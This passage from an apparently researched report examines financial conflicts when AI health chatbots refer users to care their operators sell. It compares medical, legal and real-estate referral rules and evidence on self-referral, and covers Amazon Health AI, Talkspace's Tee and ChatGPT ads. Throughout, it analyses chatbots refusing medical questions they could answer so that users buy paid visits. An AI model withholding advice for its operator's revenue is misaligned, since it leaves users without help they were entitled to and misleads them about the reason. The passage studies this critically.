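The Stark law would not cover the $50 visit in the rash example. The assistant is not a physician, the customer pays privately, and an ordinary consultation is not on the law's list of restricted services, which includes laboratory tests, scans and prescription drugs. The anti-kickback statute, by contrast, applies to anyone and covers payment for "recommending" a purchase as well as for a referral. A company that took a commission each time its chatbot sent a Medicare patient to a telehealth firm could therefore face prosecution if Medicare might pay for the visit.

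Medical ethics extends the ban to private patients. *Fee splitting*, part of the American Medical Association's ethics code, calls payment "solely for referral of a patient" unethical because patients must be able to trust that a referral reflects their medical need and the skill of whoever will treat them.

### Rules that allow the referral on conditions

Many senior doctors in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), called consultants, also treat private patients for a fee. A consultant who tells an NHS patient how long the wait will be could earn money if the patient decides to go private instead. Under the national code on private practice, consultants doing NHS work should not bring up their private services first or ask other staff to do so. They may answer if the patient asks, and the code does not restrict the fee. The drawback is that some patients who would benefit from private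 treatment won't know to ask.

The American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most US states follow in some form, generally forbid lawyers to pay people for recommending them. Lawyers at different firms may share a client's fee if the total is reasonable and the client agrees in writing to each lawyer's share. They must also either divide the fee in proportion to the work each does or both take responsibility for the whole case. A lawyer who refers a client, does little work and takes a third of the fee therefore shares responsibility for what the other lawyer does.

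Davis and Johnston describe a rule for conflicts with a lawyer's own interests that requires the client's informed consent, confirmed in writing. The lawyer must also reasonably believe that they can still represent the client competently and diligently, so the client's consent isn't always enough.

Some US jurisdictions also restrict what lawyers may sell to their own clients. Kathryn Thompson explains in *The Real Deal-Breakers* that these jurisdictions might let a lawyer sell life insurance to a client in a property deal, but not to a client whose estate the lawyer is planning. Estate planning can include deciding whether the client needs life insurance, so the lawyer would be advising on a product they sell. The retailer does something similar when its assistant responds to a medical question by offering a paid medical visit.

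The Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act (RESPA), a US law on home purchases, relies more on notice and free choice. Estate agents sometimes own part of a company that sells title insurance, which protects against flaws in the ownership of a property. RESPA bans kickbacks but lets the agent refer a buyer to the affiliated company if the buyer receives a notice of the connection and an estimate of the charges. In most cases, the buyer must also be free to choose another company. The agent may earn a return on its ownership share but no separate fee for the referral.

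The Stark law has a similar rule for doctors who refer patients for certain scans within their own practice. They must tell the patient in writing that other providers are available and supply a "written list of suppliers" in the area. Doctors who own part of a hospital must disclose this "by a time that permits the patient to make a meaningful decision". A notice that appeared only on the retailer's payment page would probably not meet that requirement. The AMA's *Physician self-referral* (2022) adds that doctors should assure patients that their ongoing care "is not conditioned on accepting the recommended referral".

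The table applies each approach to the rash example.

| Approach | Existing rule | What a similar rule would mean for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Stark law | The assistant could not send customers to the retailer's own clinicians |
| Limit on who raises the subject | NHS code on private practice | The assistant could describe the video visit only if the customer asked about paid care |
| Limit on payment | Lawyers' rules on sharing fees | The retailer could take a commission from an outside clinic only if it shared responsibility for the care |
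| Notice and free choice | RESPA and the Stark rule on scans | The assistant would have to disclose the retailer's stake and name other clinics |

Notice and free choice would do little to prevent unnecessary refusals. A list of other clinics helps the customer decide where to go, but it doesn't show whether the assistant could have answered the question. A ban would remove the financial reason for refusing too often, since a refusal would no longer lead to a sale. The NHS approach would weaken that reason, because fewer refusals would lead to a sale.

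### In-office services and the case for integrated care

Without its exceptions, the Stark law would disrupt ordinary medical practice. For example, a doctor who suspected a broken wrist could not send a Medicare patient for an X-ray at the doctor's own practice.

The main exception covers services within the practice. The referring doctor, a colleague in the same group or someone they supervise must provide the service. It must take place in a building where the group also does other medical work, or in one it uses to centralise such services. The practice, the doctor or a company they wholly own must bill for it.

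Supporters of the exception argue that it makes care faster and better coordinated. A patient can have the X-ray during the same visit, and the doctor who ordered it can act on the result immediately. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Seniors' Access to Critical Medications Act of 2024* (2024) supports pharmacies in doctors' buildings on the grounds that they help doctors coordinate doses and manage treatment. American Medical News' *AMA House of Delegates* (2008) reports that the AMA's ethics council also accepted that new business arrangements can improve quality and access, but warned that self-referral could damage trust in the profession.

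The House committee wanted to widen the exception so that these pharmacies could also post drugs to patients or give them to a caregiver. Its bill required the patient to have an existing relationship with the prescriber and to have seen them in person within the past year, not counting telehealth appointments. The committee approved the bill 41 to 0, so even strong supporters of integrated care required a real clinical relationship. A customer who has just typed a first question into the retailer's website has no such relationship with its clinicians.

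Critics reply that the same arrangement can produce both convenience and overuse. Psychiatric News' *The Ethics of Profit and Conflict of Interest* warns that doctors who own a laboratory or pharmacy may order more tests or sell more medication than necessary, "either intentionally or unconsciously". The danger is greatest in borderline cases, where good doctors could decide either way and an extra test is hard to criticise. HHS OIG's *Physician Relationships With Fellow Providers* mentions observations that doctors who invest in outside health businesses refer more patients for the services those businesses provide, which a later section examines.

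Coordination and profit can be separated to some extent. The Stark law generally forbids a group practice from basing a doctor's pay on "the volume or value of referrals", although doctors may share in the group's overall profits. Holland & Hart's *Paying Employees for Referring Healthcare Business* (2020) quotes a regulation that lets employers require their doctors to refer patients to a particular provider. The requirement must be in writing, and it does not apply if the patient prefers another provider or the insurer chooses one. These limits weaken the individual doctor's incentive, but the practice still earns money from each X-ray, and if it has two owners, each might receive half of the profit.

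The retailer could also argue for integrated care, but only if it passes the conversation on to its clinician. A customer who has to explain everything again to a stranger gets none of the benefits of coordination, even though the retailer still makes the sale.

The law also makes an exception for rural providers that supply substantially all of their restricted services to people living in rural areas, where a ban could leave patients without a nearby provider. The retailer could make a similar argument about customers in remote areas.

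Prepaid health plans are also exempt. A plan that receives a fixed payment for each member loses money when it provides more care, which corresponds to a negative margin in the referral formula. The Stark law therefore addresses the opposite risk by barring doctors' incentive plans from including a specific payment "as an inducement to reduce or limit medically necessary services" for an individual patient. A retailer that sold a monthly plan with unlimited video visits would gain both from sending customers to the plan and from discouraging subscribers from using it.

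### Which reasons for strict rules apply to chatbots

People usually argue for strict medical rules on the grounds that patients lack doctors' expertise and depend on them. An HHS OIG guide for doctors says that patients rely on doctors' training when their health is most vulnerable. The encyclopedia article *Conflict of Interest* adds that illness can impair patients physically, emotionally and rationally, and that they typically lack the knowledge to treat themselves.

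Those arguments don't explain the rules for lawyers. Davis and Johnston observe that clients in law, accounting, architecture and engineering are usually healthier, calmer and better informed than patients, and have more bargaining power. Yet lawyers have some of the strictest conflict rules of all, which Davis and Johnston link to the lawyer's strong obligations of loyalty and confidentiality. An estate agent who recommends a title insurer often works for the seller and may owe the buyer no comparable loyalty. This could help explain why RESPA permits the referral with notice.

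A health chatbot offers something close to expert judgment when it advises on how urgently someone needs care. The retailer's assistant recommended a video visit, so a customer could reasonably infer that the rash was neither an emergency nor safe to ignore. That inference weakens any objection by the retailer that its assistant gave no judgment because it declined to assess the rash.

How much users depend on the chatbot varies with the request. A customer who wants a refund can usually tell whether the answer helped, but someone with a spreading rash may, like a patient, be frightened and unable to judge the advice. They could ask a rival chatbot, but have little reason to unless they doubt the refusal.

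The duty of loyalty is the weakest part of the comparison. Common-law courts generally impose a fiduciary duty, the law's strict form of loyalty, only on someone who has undertaken to act for another person and has discretion over that person's interests. A retailer that runs a shopping assistant has undertaken very little. A retailer that advertises a health assistant that will look after the customer's interests comes closer to meeting this test, although the customer still decides what to do.

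The features that justify strict rules can therefore be present in one reply and absent from the next. When the assistant quotes the price of a cream, it acts as a shop assistant, and a ban on promoting the retailer's products would make little sense. Its role is closer to a triage nurse's when it responds to symptoms, and there is a good case for applying rules like those for doctors. These rules could depend on the subject of the conversation, so the operator would not need to be licensed as a health company.

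Some of the strictness has little to do with the doctor-patient relationship. The House committee describes the Stark law as protecting the integrity of Medicare as well as patients, and the anti-kickback statute covers only federal health programmes. This explains why neither law usually applies when people pay for their own care, but it doesn't mean those people need less protection.

Thompson supports general rules partly because nobody can reliably determine how much a doctor's finances affected a decision. This argument may be weaker for chatbots, because an operator can send the same thousand messages to its chatbot with and without the instruction to offer a paid service, and compare the refusals. The comparison would miss some cases, but an inspector with access to the system prompt could identify many of the refusals that the instruction caused, and a regulator could act on those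 without banning the referral. Without that access, outsiders know as little about the operator's motives as patients know about a doctor's, and Thompson's argument applies to chatbots too.

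## What payment does to referrals in medicine and other trades

According to the referral formula, a doctor who earns money from a scan will order it for patients who are less likely to need it. Researchers have looked for this effect in insurance claims, mainly in the United States, where a doctor can buy a scanner and bill for each use.

### Doctors who own their scanners

Hillman and colleagues (1990) used private insurance claims to compare doctors who had imaging equipment in their offices with doctors who always sent patients to a radiologist. They examined 65,517 episodes of care by 6,419 doctors, covering acute upper respiratory symptoms, pregnancy, low back pain, and difficulty urinating in men. In all four groups, the doctors with their own equipment obtained images 4.0 to 4.5 times as often. They also usually charged more per image, so the average imaging bill was 4.4 to 7.5 times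 as high. The results held when the researchers accounted for each doctor's specialty.

Hillman and colleagues could not tell whether the doctors with imaging equipment ordered too many images or the doctors without it ordered too few.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, later studied Medicare claims for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and computed tomography (CT) scans. Clinicians self-refer when they send patients to a provider in which they or their family have a financial interest. According to GAO's *Medicare* (2012), clinicians who self-referred patients for MRI in 2010 ordered an average of 36.4 MRI scans each, compared with 14.4 for those who did not. For CT, the averages were 73.2 and 32.3. The self-referrers' patients were slightly healthier by Medicare's risk score, so sicker patients don't explain the gap.

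These averages exaggerate the difference. GAO counted anyone who made even one self-referral during the year as a self-referrer, so doctors who ordered more scans had more chances to be counted. Self-referrers also tended to work in specialties that order more scans. For the specialties with the most self-referrers, GAO estimated what self-referrers' MRI scans would have cost Medicare if they had referred at the same rate as other clinicians with the same specialty and practice size. The scans actually cost $380 million, about 18% more than the estimated $323 million. For CT, the difference was about 15%. These differences are far smaller than the raw averages suggest, but together they still amount to more than 400,000 extra scans and $109 million in one year.

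### Whether heavy users buy the machines

An MRI machine is a better investment for a doctor who already orders many scans. If that explains why owners order more scans than other doctors, taking their machines away would do little to reduce the number they order.

*In-office magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) equipment ownership and MRI volume* (Ohsfeldt, Li and Schneider, 2015) found some support for this among orthopaedic surgeons. Surgeons whose practices bought a first MRI machine ordered 1.46 scans per 100 Medicare visits in the year before the purchase, compared with 0.60 among surgeons whose practices did not buy one.

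Comparing the same doctors before and after the purchase removes the effect of constant differences between them, such as a cautious temperament or a large share of patients with bad knees. Researchers can then remove general trends by subtracting the change among doctors whose ownership stayed the same.

GAO compared the 2008 and 2010 referrals of clinicians who began to self-refer in 2009. Their average number of MRI referrals rose 67%, from 25.1 to 42.0, and their CT referrals rose by about the same proportion. Over the same period, MRI referrals fell by 6.8% among clinicians who never self-referred and by 3.4% among those who self-referred throughout.

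Some of these clinicians had bought or leased a machine, but others had joined a practice that already owned one, and a new practice can bring more patients and different habits. Among those who stayed in the same practice, MRI referrals rose by 21.0% and CT referrals by 14.4%. These are better estimates of the effect of ownership, though they may be too low. GAO assumed that clinicians had stayed if the business they sent the most scans to was the same every year from 2007 to 2010, which could leave out a doctor whose practice bought a machine and moved most of its scans in-house.

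In *Acquisition of MRI equipment by doctors drives up imaging use and spending* (2010), Laurence Baker of Stanford University followed orthopaedic surgeons and neurologists who began billing Medicare for MRI between 1999 and 2005. Once the surgeons could bill, the number of MRI scans within 30 days of a first visit rose by about 38%. Before the purchase, as HealthExec's *Health Affairs* reports, the future owners already ordered more scans than other doctors, but their use had not been growing any faster. In the first quarter after billing began, the gap between these surgeons and other surgeons grew from about 20 scans per 1,000 episodes of care to about 45. If they had bought machines because their need for scans was growing, the increase should have started earlier.

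Ohsfeldt and colleagues made a similar comparison and found no significant increase. They matched 23 practices that bought a machine between 2007 and 2009 with 23 that did not, and followed 433 doctors. Scans per 100 Medicare visits rose from 1.46 to 1.53 among the buyers and from 0.60 to 0.92 among the others. Their data were better than GAO's in one respect, because they asked practices when they bought their machines, while GAO had to infer financial ties from tax numbers on claims.

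But 46 practices is a small sample. The published p-values imply that the fully adjusted model could have missed a rise of up to about 13%, and the simplest model could have missed a rise of up to about 40%, as large as the one Baker found. The practices were also poorly matched, since the buyers started out ordering more than twice as many scans per visit as the practices they were matched with. The researchers worked under a contract with the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, whose members have an interest in keeping the right to own scanners.

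Two of the three before-and-after comparisons suggest an increase of 14% to 38%, and the third suggests little or none. All three may well omit a relevant factor, since a practice may buy a machine when it expects more patients who need scans.

 Adjusting for past referrals can't rule that out.

Even a real increase in imaging could be good for patients. Ohsfeldt and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which people with low back pain did better with early imaging. The records give only limited support to the owners' argument that an in-house scanner saves patients a second trip. GAO cites an official finding that fewer than one in four MRI and CT scans took place on the day of an office visit, and Baker found that much of the increase in MRI was in scans done after the day of the first visit.

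GAO recommended that Medicare pay less when the same clinician orders and performs a scan. The US health department objected that doctors might order even more scans to protect their income. The referral formula leaves out any income target the referrer has, so in the formula a smaller margin always means fewer referrals.

### Drug makers' websites

Money can also come from a company that sells what the doctor prescribes. Eli Lilly and Pfizer describe their drugs on the websites LillyDirect and PfizerForAll, which link visitors to telehealth companies whose clinicians can prescribe them. The offices of four US senators investigated these links for nine months. Their report, *Big Pharma's New Sales Scheme* (Durbin, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), states that 4,394 people had a telehealth visit through LillyDirect between July and December 2024, and 3,251 of them (74%) received a prescription.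 Through PfizerForAll, 277 of 325 people (85%) received one over about four and a half months.

Lilly's contracts with three telehealth companies came to $942,500. All the companies said the drug makers paid no bonus per prescription. A spokesperson for Durbin's office said that the findings did not show bonuses tied to a specific volume of prescriptions, but that the payments and the funnelling of patients still raised concerns (Thorp, 2025, *Senators raise questions about deals between telehealth and drug companies*).

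A rate of 74% or 85% is hard to interpret without a comparison group. The senators' figures provide one for 9amHealth, which treats obesity and diabetes. According to Fierce Pharma's *'Abuse of power'*, its clinicians gave prescriptions to 512 of the 620 patients who came from LillyDirect, or about 83%, compared with 39% of its patients overall. But the two groups probably wanted different things. Someone who arrives from a drug maker's website may already have a drug in mind, so the comparison has the same weakness as comparing doctors who own scanners with those who don't. At Populus, a former Pfizer partner, more than 95% of all patients who paid for a consultation received a prescription, a figure that includes patients Pfizer had not sent.

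Lilly replied that the report mischaracterised its website, and that the clinicians use their own judgment and receive no incentive to prescribe its drugs. Pfizer also denied paying clinicians for prescriptions. 9amHealth said the investigators had misrepresented how it practises medicine, and that 61% of its patients receive no prescription. Ovalle's *Drugmaker telehealth deals risk unnecessary prescribing, Senate probe finds* also quotes Chad Ellimoottil, a telehealth researcher at the University of Michigan, who said it was hard to draw conclusions without the underlying data. The high rates could reflect inappropriate prescribing or better access for people who need the drugs.

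The report's details about the visits are more revealing than the rates. Cove, a migraine company working with Lilly, let patients pick a drug before the consultation. UpScriptHealth, Pfizer's partner, advertised to clinicians that they could complete 6 to 10 visits an hour, approving or denying a prescription request in each. That leaves six to ten minutes per patient and little opportunity to suggest a different treatment, even if nobody pays the clinician to prescribe.

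In January 2026, the health department's inspector general listed conditions that would lower the legal risk of drug makers' direct sales, including that the prescription come from an independent prescriber. In a letter published in *Following Big Pharma's Troubling Schemes With DTC Telehealth Platforms* (Office of Senator Dick Durbin, 2026), three of the senators questioned whether a telehealth company chosen by the drug maker could meet that condition. The arrangements have continued to spread. *Counsel Health launches AI-native weight management program, inks partnership with Lilly Direct* (Gleeson, 2026) reports that a primary care company built around AI would offer its weight programme through LillyDirect. In November, Lilly agreed to supply two obesity drugs to patients of the telehealth company Hims & Hers, according to *Lilly–Hims & Hers GLP-1 Deal Tests Whether Convenience Can Deliver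 Continuity* (Gerlach, 2026).

### Services the buyer cannot judge

Patients can rarely check whether they needed a scan or a prescription. Economists call such services credence goods. The seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the buyer often can't judge even afterwards. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast them with search goods such as clothes, which people inspect before buying, and experience goods such as wine, which they can judge after drinking. After a car repair, by contrast, the driver can tell that the car runs, but not whether the replaced part would have lasted another five years.

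Sellers who know better than their customers what the customers need can provide too much, provide too little, or charge for work they haven't done. Researchers can detect this by sending in a customer whose needs they already know.

For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a man in his 20s with a recent X-ray to 180 dentists in Switzerland for a recommendation and a cost estimate, according to The Journalist's Resource. He had a superficial cavity on one tooth. Swiss guidelines recommend brushing such a cavity regularly and checking it again in a year, without a filling, but 28% of the dentists recommended treatment.

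Every dentist saw the same teeth, so differences between patients can't explain the result, though they might in the claims studies. Some of the 28% may still reflect honest error or a more cautious view of small cavities. But dentists with shorter waiting times were more likely to propose unnecessary treatment, as one would expect if they had appointments to fill. An unfilled appointment makes the next patient more profitable, which raises the margin in the formula. The number of other dentists nearby made no significant difference. On standard visits, dentists recommended unnecessary treatment less often when the patient appeared to have a higher socio-economic status.

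Other trades have the same problem. Rasch and Waibel found that garages had a stronger incentive to overcharge when they cared little about their reputation or were in financial trouble. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews research on fraud in a range of such markets.

### Gatekeepers paid to limit care

An insurer or employer may require patients to go through a doctor or company that decides whether they get a treatment, and may want that gatekeeper to keep spending down. Some gatekeepers therefore gain more by refusing a referral than by making one, which gives them a reason to refer too few people.

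Telehealth companies that handle obesity drugs can have an incentive to limit their use or to encourage it. Lupkin (2026), in *Primary care doctors raise alarm as telehealth companies get involved*, reported that employers want these companies to limit spending on the drugs as well as help patients change their habits. A power plant worker in California had a prescription for one of the drugs to treat sleep apnoea, but his insurer required him to use the online company Vida Health before it would approve the drug. Someone who looked for a similar drug on LillyDirect would have reached a telehealth company under contract to the manufacturer.

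Lupkin's description of the incentive doesn't show how many patients went without a drug they needed. Under-referral is also harder to measure than over-referral, because GAO can count the claims for extra scans, but a referral that never happens leaves no claim. Researchers would need to know independently who needed care, perhaps by sending gatekeepers a test patient with a real illness.

Patients may notice some under-referral more easily than over-referral. The man with sleep apnoea would know if he didn't get his drug, while someone who has an unnecessary scan may be grateful for it. But if a gatekeeper tells a patient that a dangerous mole is harmless, the patient has no reason to complain until the illness gets worse.

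### What applies to chatbots

A refusal on grounds of competence resembles a credence good, whose quality buyers can't judge even after buying it. If the customer with the rash pays $50 and the clinician says it is harmless, the customer still doesn't know whether the assistant could have said so for free. That uncertainty weakens OpenAI's argument that an open market will punish operators whose rules are too restrictive. Dentists with many competitors nearby were no less likely to recommend unnecessary treatment, and an unnecessary refusal may be no easier for a chatbot's users to spot.

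Cause is also hard to separate from selection, for chatbots as for doctors. A doctor who already orders many scans has the most to gain from buying a scanner, and a company whose chatbot already turns away many medical questions has the most to gain from opening a video clinic. A high refusal rate at a company with a clinic would therefore not show that the clinic caused it. Comparing the company's refusal rates before and after the clinic opened would give better evidence, provided the company had not changed the model at the same time.

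These percentages do not apply to language models. A doctor who buys a scanner earns money from it and decides about each patient separately, so many borderline cases can add up to a modest average increase in scans. A language model earns nothing from a video visit and may have no information that the retailer does. If the retailer opens a clinic but leaves the assistant's instructions unchanged, refusals may not change either. If it adds a line telling the assistant to offer a visit for every skin question, the effect could reach every customer the same day. The retailer could also switch the line on when its clinicians had free appointments, which would produce the pattern seen among dentists with short waiting times. Experiments on language models, covered in a later section, are a better guide to the size of the effect.

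The medical studies also measure services ordered in addition to advice, rather than refusals to give it. A surgeon who orders an unnecessary MRI scan has usually examined the patient and can still answer questions about the knee. The retailer's assistant makes its sale by withholding advice, so a customer who can't afford the $50 visit doesn't get the list of warning signs either.

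## Chatbots that refer users to care their operators sell or advertise

The retailer in the rash example is fictional, but Amazon runs a similar service. It owns a pharmacy and One Medical, a primary care company that treats patients in person, by video and by message. Its assistant, Health AI, answers medical questions on the same website where Amazon sells skin cream.

### Amazon Health AI

In January 2026, Amazon released Health AI to members of One Medical through the One Medical app. The assistant explains lab results, gives guidance on symptoms, books appointments and renews prescriptions. When a question calls for a clinician's judgment, it offers messaging, an immediate video call or an appointment with One Medical. These users were already One Medical patients, so the assistant was mostly sending them back to their own doctors.

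In March, Amazon began opening its Health AI assistant to visitors to its main website, including people who had never used One Medical. MedCity News' *Amazon One Medical CMO* reports that the assistant sends users who need a licensed clinician to One Medical's pay-per-visit service. A visit costs $29 and includes 14 days of follow-up messages. As an introductory offer, eligible members of Prime, Amazon's paid subscription programme, get up to five free message visits for more than 30 common conditions, such as pink eye, acid reflux and hair loss. One Medical membership costs $99 a year for Prime members and $199 for everyone else.

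The free visits lower the chance of illness at which a referral is worthwhile. Suppose a message visit takes up $5 worth of the user's time, and a missed illness costs $4,950, as in the referral formula. A user who pays $29 should see a clinician once the chance of illness reaches about 0.7%, but a user with a free visit should see one at about 0.1%. Amazon could therefore refer Prime members much more readily than other users without acting against the members' interests.

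Amazon earns no fee from a free visit, but it may gain a patient who later pays for membership. In Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website*, Andrew Diamond, One Medical's chief medical officer, said he wanted Health AI to reach many more people, partly because it could introduce them to One Medical's care.

Amazon's Health AI directs customers to a human provider when it is uncertain about a clinical recommendation. Amazon does not say how uncertain it has to be, and a small change in that threshold could send many more people to One Medical. Diamond told Fierce Healthcare that Health AI could meet many people's needs without a doctor, especially if they gave it access to their medical records. That suggests the threshold isn't so low that every question leads to a visit, but Diamond gave no figure.

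Users can fill a prescription at any pharmacy, including Amazon's, but when they need a clinician, Health AI connects them to One Medical, and Amazon describes no option to book with an unconnected practice. One Medical works with partner health systems, such as Rush in Chicago and Cleveland Clinic, for specialist care. Users can still take the assistant's advice to their own doctor, and Amazon presents Health AI as supporting that relationship. Health AI also recommends products from Amazon's shop when users ask for them, much as the NHS code lets consultants discuss private treatment if the patient brings it up.

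The assistant can also send the One Medical clinician a summary of the conversation, along with details such as allergies and current medicines, so the patient doesn't have to explain everything twice. Patients can decline to share the summary, an option Diamond considers important because some people tell an AI things they would not tell their doctor.

### Talkspace's Tee

Talkspace, an online therapy company with about 6,000 clinicians, launched a chatbot called Tee in June 2026. Tee is for adults who want to talk through problems such as stress, anxiety or a difficult relationship. Talkspace charges $19.99 a month after a free week, so it earns money from both the conversations and any therapy that follows.

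According to Talkspace's *Does Tee Offer Emergency or Crisis Help?*, users first answer screening questions about self-harm, and Tee may block anyone who appears to be in crisis and show them emergency resources. Software then monitors the conversations. If it detects severe risk, Tee may lock the chat, alert a supervising clinician and refer the user to crisis services. The clinician decides whether to intervene. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce reports that intervention could mean scheduling a therapy appointment, arranging emergency care or, in extreme cases, sending the police to check on the user.

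Talkspace's launch announcement promised "real-time oversight by licensed clinicians", but its product page, *A private place to talk about anything, at any time*, warns that "there is no real-time human monitoring of your conversations". Both statements could be accurate if clinicians respond immediately to alerts but don't otherwise read the chats. A customer who saw only the announcement could easily expect more oversight than that.

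For users who aren't in crisis but would benefit from a therapist, the product page says, "you'll be directed to sign up for Talkspace therapy." According to Talkspace's *Why Did I Get Blocked?*, Tee may also cancel their subscription, refund any unused time and refer them to Talkspace for a licensed provider. Tee also cancels the subscriptions of users it identifies as under 18, and the help page directs them to Talkspace's therapy for teenagers.

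In a crisis, Talkspace sends people to services that earn it nothing, such as 988 and the Crisis Text Line. It also promises to refer users to "outside support or human care when needed", but its guidance on Tee names outside services only for emergencies and names Talkspace's own therapy service for everyone else.

The refund removes the incentive to keep a seriously ill user talking for the subscription revenue. But Talkspace can earn more from therapy than from Tee. On an earnings call in February, Talkspace (2026) reported $47.7 million in quarterly revenue from its insurance business and 450,000 sessions, or about $106 a session. One session brings in more than five months of a Tee subscription, although Talkspace has to pay the therapist out of that.

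Some users would still pay less for a human therapist than for Tee, Talkspace's chatbot. Talkspace's *Tee Services + Out-of-Pocket Pricing* states that health plans don't cover Tee, while most major US insurers cover Talkspace therapy. The average patient pays $10 a session, and many pay nothing. If the referral was unnecessary, the insurer would pay most of the cost. A user without insurance could lose access to the chatbot and be unable to afford the therapist.

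Talkspace's executives expected the company's chatbot, Tee, to bring in patients. Jon Cohen, the chief executive, told investors before the launch that it would extend clinicians' reach while "identifying new users who may need human interaction". Ian Harris, the finance chief, said it would help the company retain visitors to its site "who are not monetizing at all". Harris was mainly describing people who weren't ready for therapy but might pay for a chatbot. Talkspace could profit from finding people who need therapy, and neither remark shows that it designed Tee to refer anyone else.

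Tee also provides less continuity than Health AI, because Talkspace does not share Tee conversations with a user's Talkspace therapist. This protects users who want privacy, but someone who moves from Tee to therapy has to start again. Talkspace can argue that it offers quick access to a therapist, but it has a weaker claim to integrated care.

Becker's Behavioral Health's *Millions turn to AI chatbots for mental health advice* reports that Universal Health Services, a hospital company, has bought Talkspace for about $835 million. Universal has more than 300 inpatient behavioural health facilities in the United States and could offer Tee to its own patients. Cohen told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that Talkspace would get far more referrals as a result. Universal could also profit if Talkspace's therapists sent patients to its hospitals, although Cohen did not describe any plan to do this.

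### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI can earn money from a health question even if ChatGPT's answer doesn't refer the user anywhere, because it shows ads below some replies. Advertisers bid in an auction and pay for either views or clicks, according to OpenAI's guide for them, *Ads in ChatGPT*, which recommends starting bids of $3 to $5 a click. The system selects ads partly based on the current conversation. Subscribers to the Plus, Pro and business plans don't see ads, and neither do users OpenAI identifies as under 18.

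OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. It promised in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) not to show them near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". The changelog in its *Ad policies* (2026) lists several changes to the rules since then.

| Month in 2026 | Rule or change |
|---|---|
| February | No ads near health, mental health or politics |
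| April | Ads no longer blocked by default near medical, legal and financial advice, but still barred from sensitive conversations |
| July | Clearer rules on which health and financial advertisers are eligible, and in which countries |
| August | Licensed US professionals may advertise legal services |
| September | OpenAI clarifies that it may refuse ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position |
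| November | More detail on where ads may appear and what advertisers must do |

Under its current policy, dated 20 November, OpenAI does not allow ads in conversations about "a sensitive health condition" affecting the user, a relative or a close friend, or about a particular person's significant mental distress. A passing mention of these subjects does not necessarily block an ad. In the United States, OpenAI approves health advertisers case by case, in categories that include hospitals and urgent care, dental services, medical tests and health insurance. It generally prohibits health care ads in other countries.

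A lot therefore depends on what OpenAI counts as sensitive. The February rule would have kept ads away from a question about a spreading rash. Under the November policy, an urgent care clinic's ad could appear below the answer if OpenAI's system didn't class the rash as a sensitive condition. The ad could help someone who needed a clinic that day, but OpenAI had originally promised not to show such ads.

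OpenAI did not correct that promise when it changed the rule. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reports that the company had updated the February announcement three times by August, most recently to add countries, without changing the original wording. A user who checked the announcement after April could have concluded that ads were still barred from all health conversations.

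The same article describes tests by SE Ranking, which sells ad-tracking tools. On 23 July, the company collected ChatGPT's responses to 50,006 commercial prompts. Ads appeared with 28.69% of the prompts about health care and 25.94% of all prompts. The company did not publish the prompts, and its healthcare category covered commercial queries, not personal conversations about illness. As Search Engine Journal notes, the figures don't show whether ads appeared in conversations that OpenAI's rules are meant to protect.

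In November, the health care marketing company WebMD Ignite began helping US health systems buy ads in ChatGPT. Pennic (2026), in *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems*, reports that one of the first campaigns is for cardiology at an academic medical centre. WebMD Ignite plans and runs the campaigns, but OpenAI decides who may advertise, approves the ads and controls when they appear. Someone comparing local heart clinics might see one of these ads, but under OpenAI's policy, someone describing their own heart disease should not.

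### An ad beside the answer and a referral inside it

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If it keeps that promise, a user can ignore the ad and still follow the advice. When Health AI recommends a One Medical visit, the same message contains both the advice and the sales offer. A user who turns down the offer has to work out how much of the advice still applies, including whether they need to see a clinician at all.

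Ads can still give OpenAI a financial interest in referrals. For example, OpenAI's default rule for legal questions is that the answer should recommend a professional where appropriate. Since August, licensed US lawyers have been able to advertise below such answers, unless the conversation involves "urgent legal jeopardy" or another excluded subject. OpenAI doesn't sell the recommendation to see a lawyer, but the recommendation may make the user more likely to click the ad.

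OpenAI trains the model and sells the ads, so it could gain from a model that recommended professionals more often. The gain from each click would be small, and OpenAI's rules forbid its models from pursuing revenue for the company. Someone could test for this effect by comparing how often ChatGPT recommends lawyers on its free plan, which has ads, and on its paid plans, as long as the model and settings were the same.

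Companies also try to get ChatGPT to mention them without buying an ad. Cohen told investors that Talkspace has staff working to make it appear in answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In the last quarter of 2025, these chatbots accounted for a growing share of Talkspace's traffic and checkouts. If ChatGPT recommends Talkspace in such an answer, OpenAI earns nothing from the referral, but Talkspace's marketing may have influenced it, and the user would see no "sponsored" label.

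### Speed, continuity and control

Supporters of these services emphasise speed. Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, cites a 2025 survey in which patients in US cities waited an average of 23.5 days for a nonurgent physical with a family doctor. One Medical often has an appointment on the same or the next day. This comparison probably overstates how much time Health AI saves someone with pink eye, because the survey measured waits for routine check-ups and that patient may be able to use a walk-in clinic.

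Access to medical records is a stronger argument. With the user's permission, Health AI can use diagnoses, medicines, lab results and clinical notes from other providers. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, ChatGPT Health sent far more patients to a doctor unnecessarily when it lacked test results and examination findings. An assistant with access to the record should therefore be able to answer more questions itself. Amazon asks users to grant this permission to One Medical, so owning the practice may help Amazon build a better assistant as well as sell visits.

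Before launching Health AI, Amazon also required it to match or exceed clinicians on safety-critical decisions in simulated conversations. The launch announcements don't include the results, and a safety test wouldn't necessarily count needless referrals as errors.

Critics question whether companies should profit from such personal conversations at all. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called combining ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. It suggests that OpenAI changed course after internal documents projected a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026. The projected loss would explain why OpenAI wanted more revenue, but it isn't evidence that ads have changed ChatGPT's answers.

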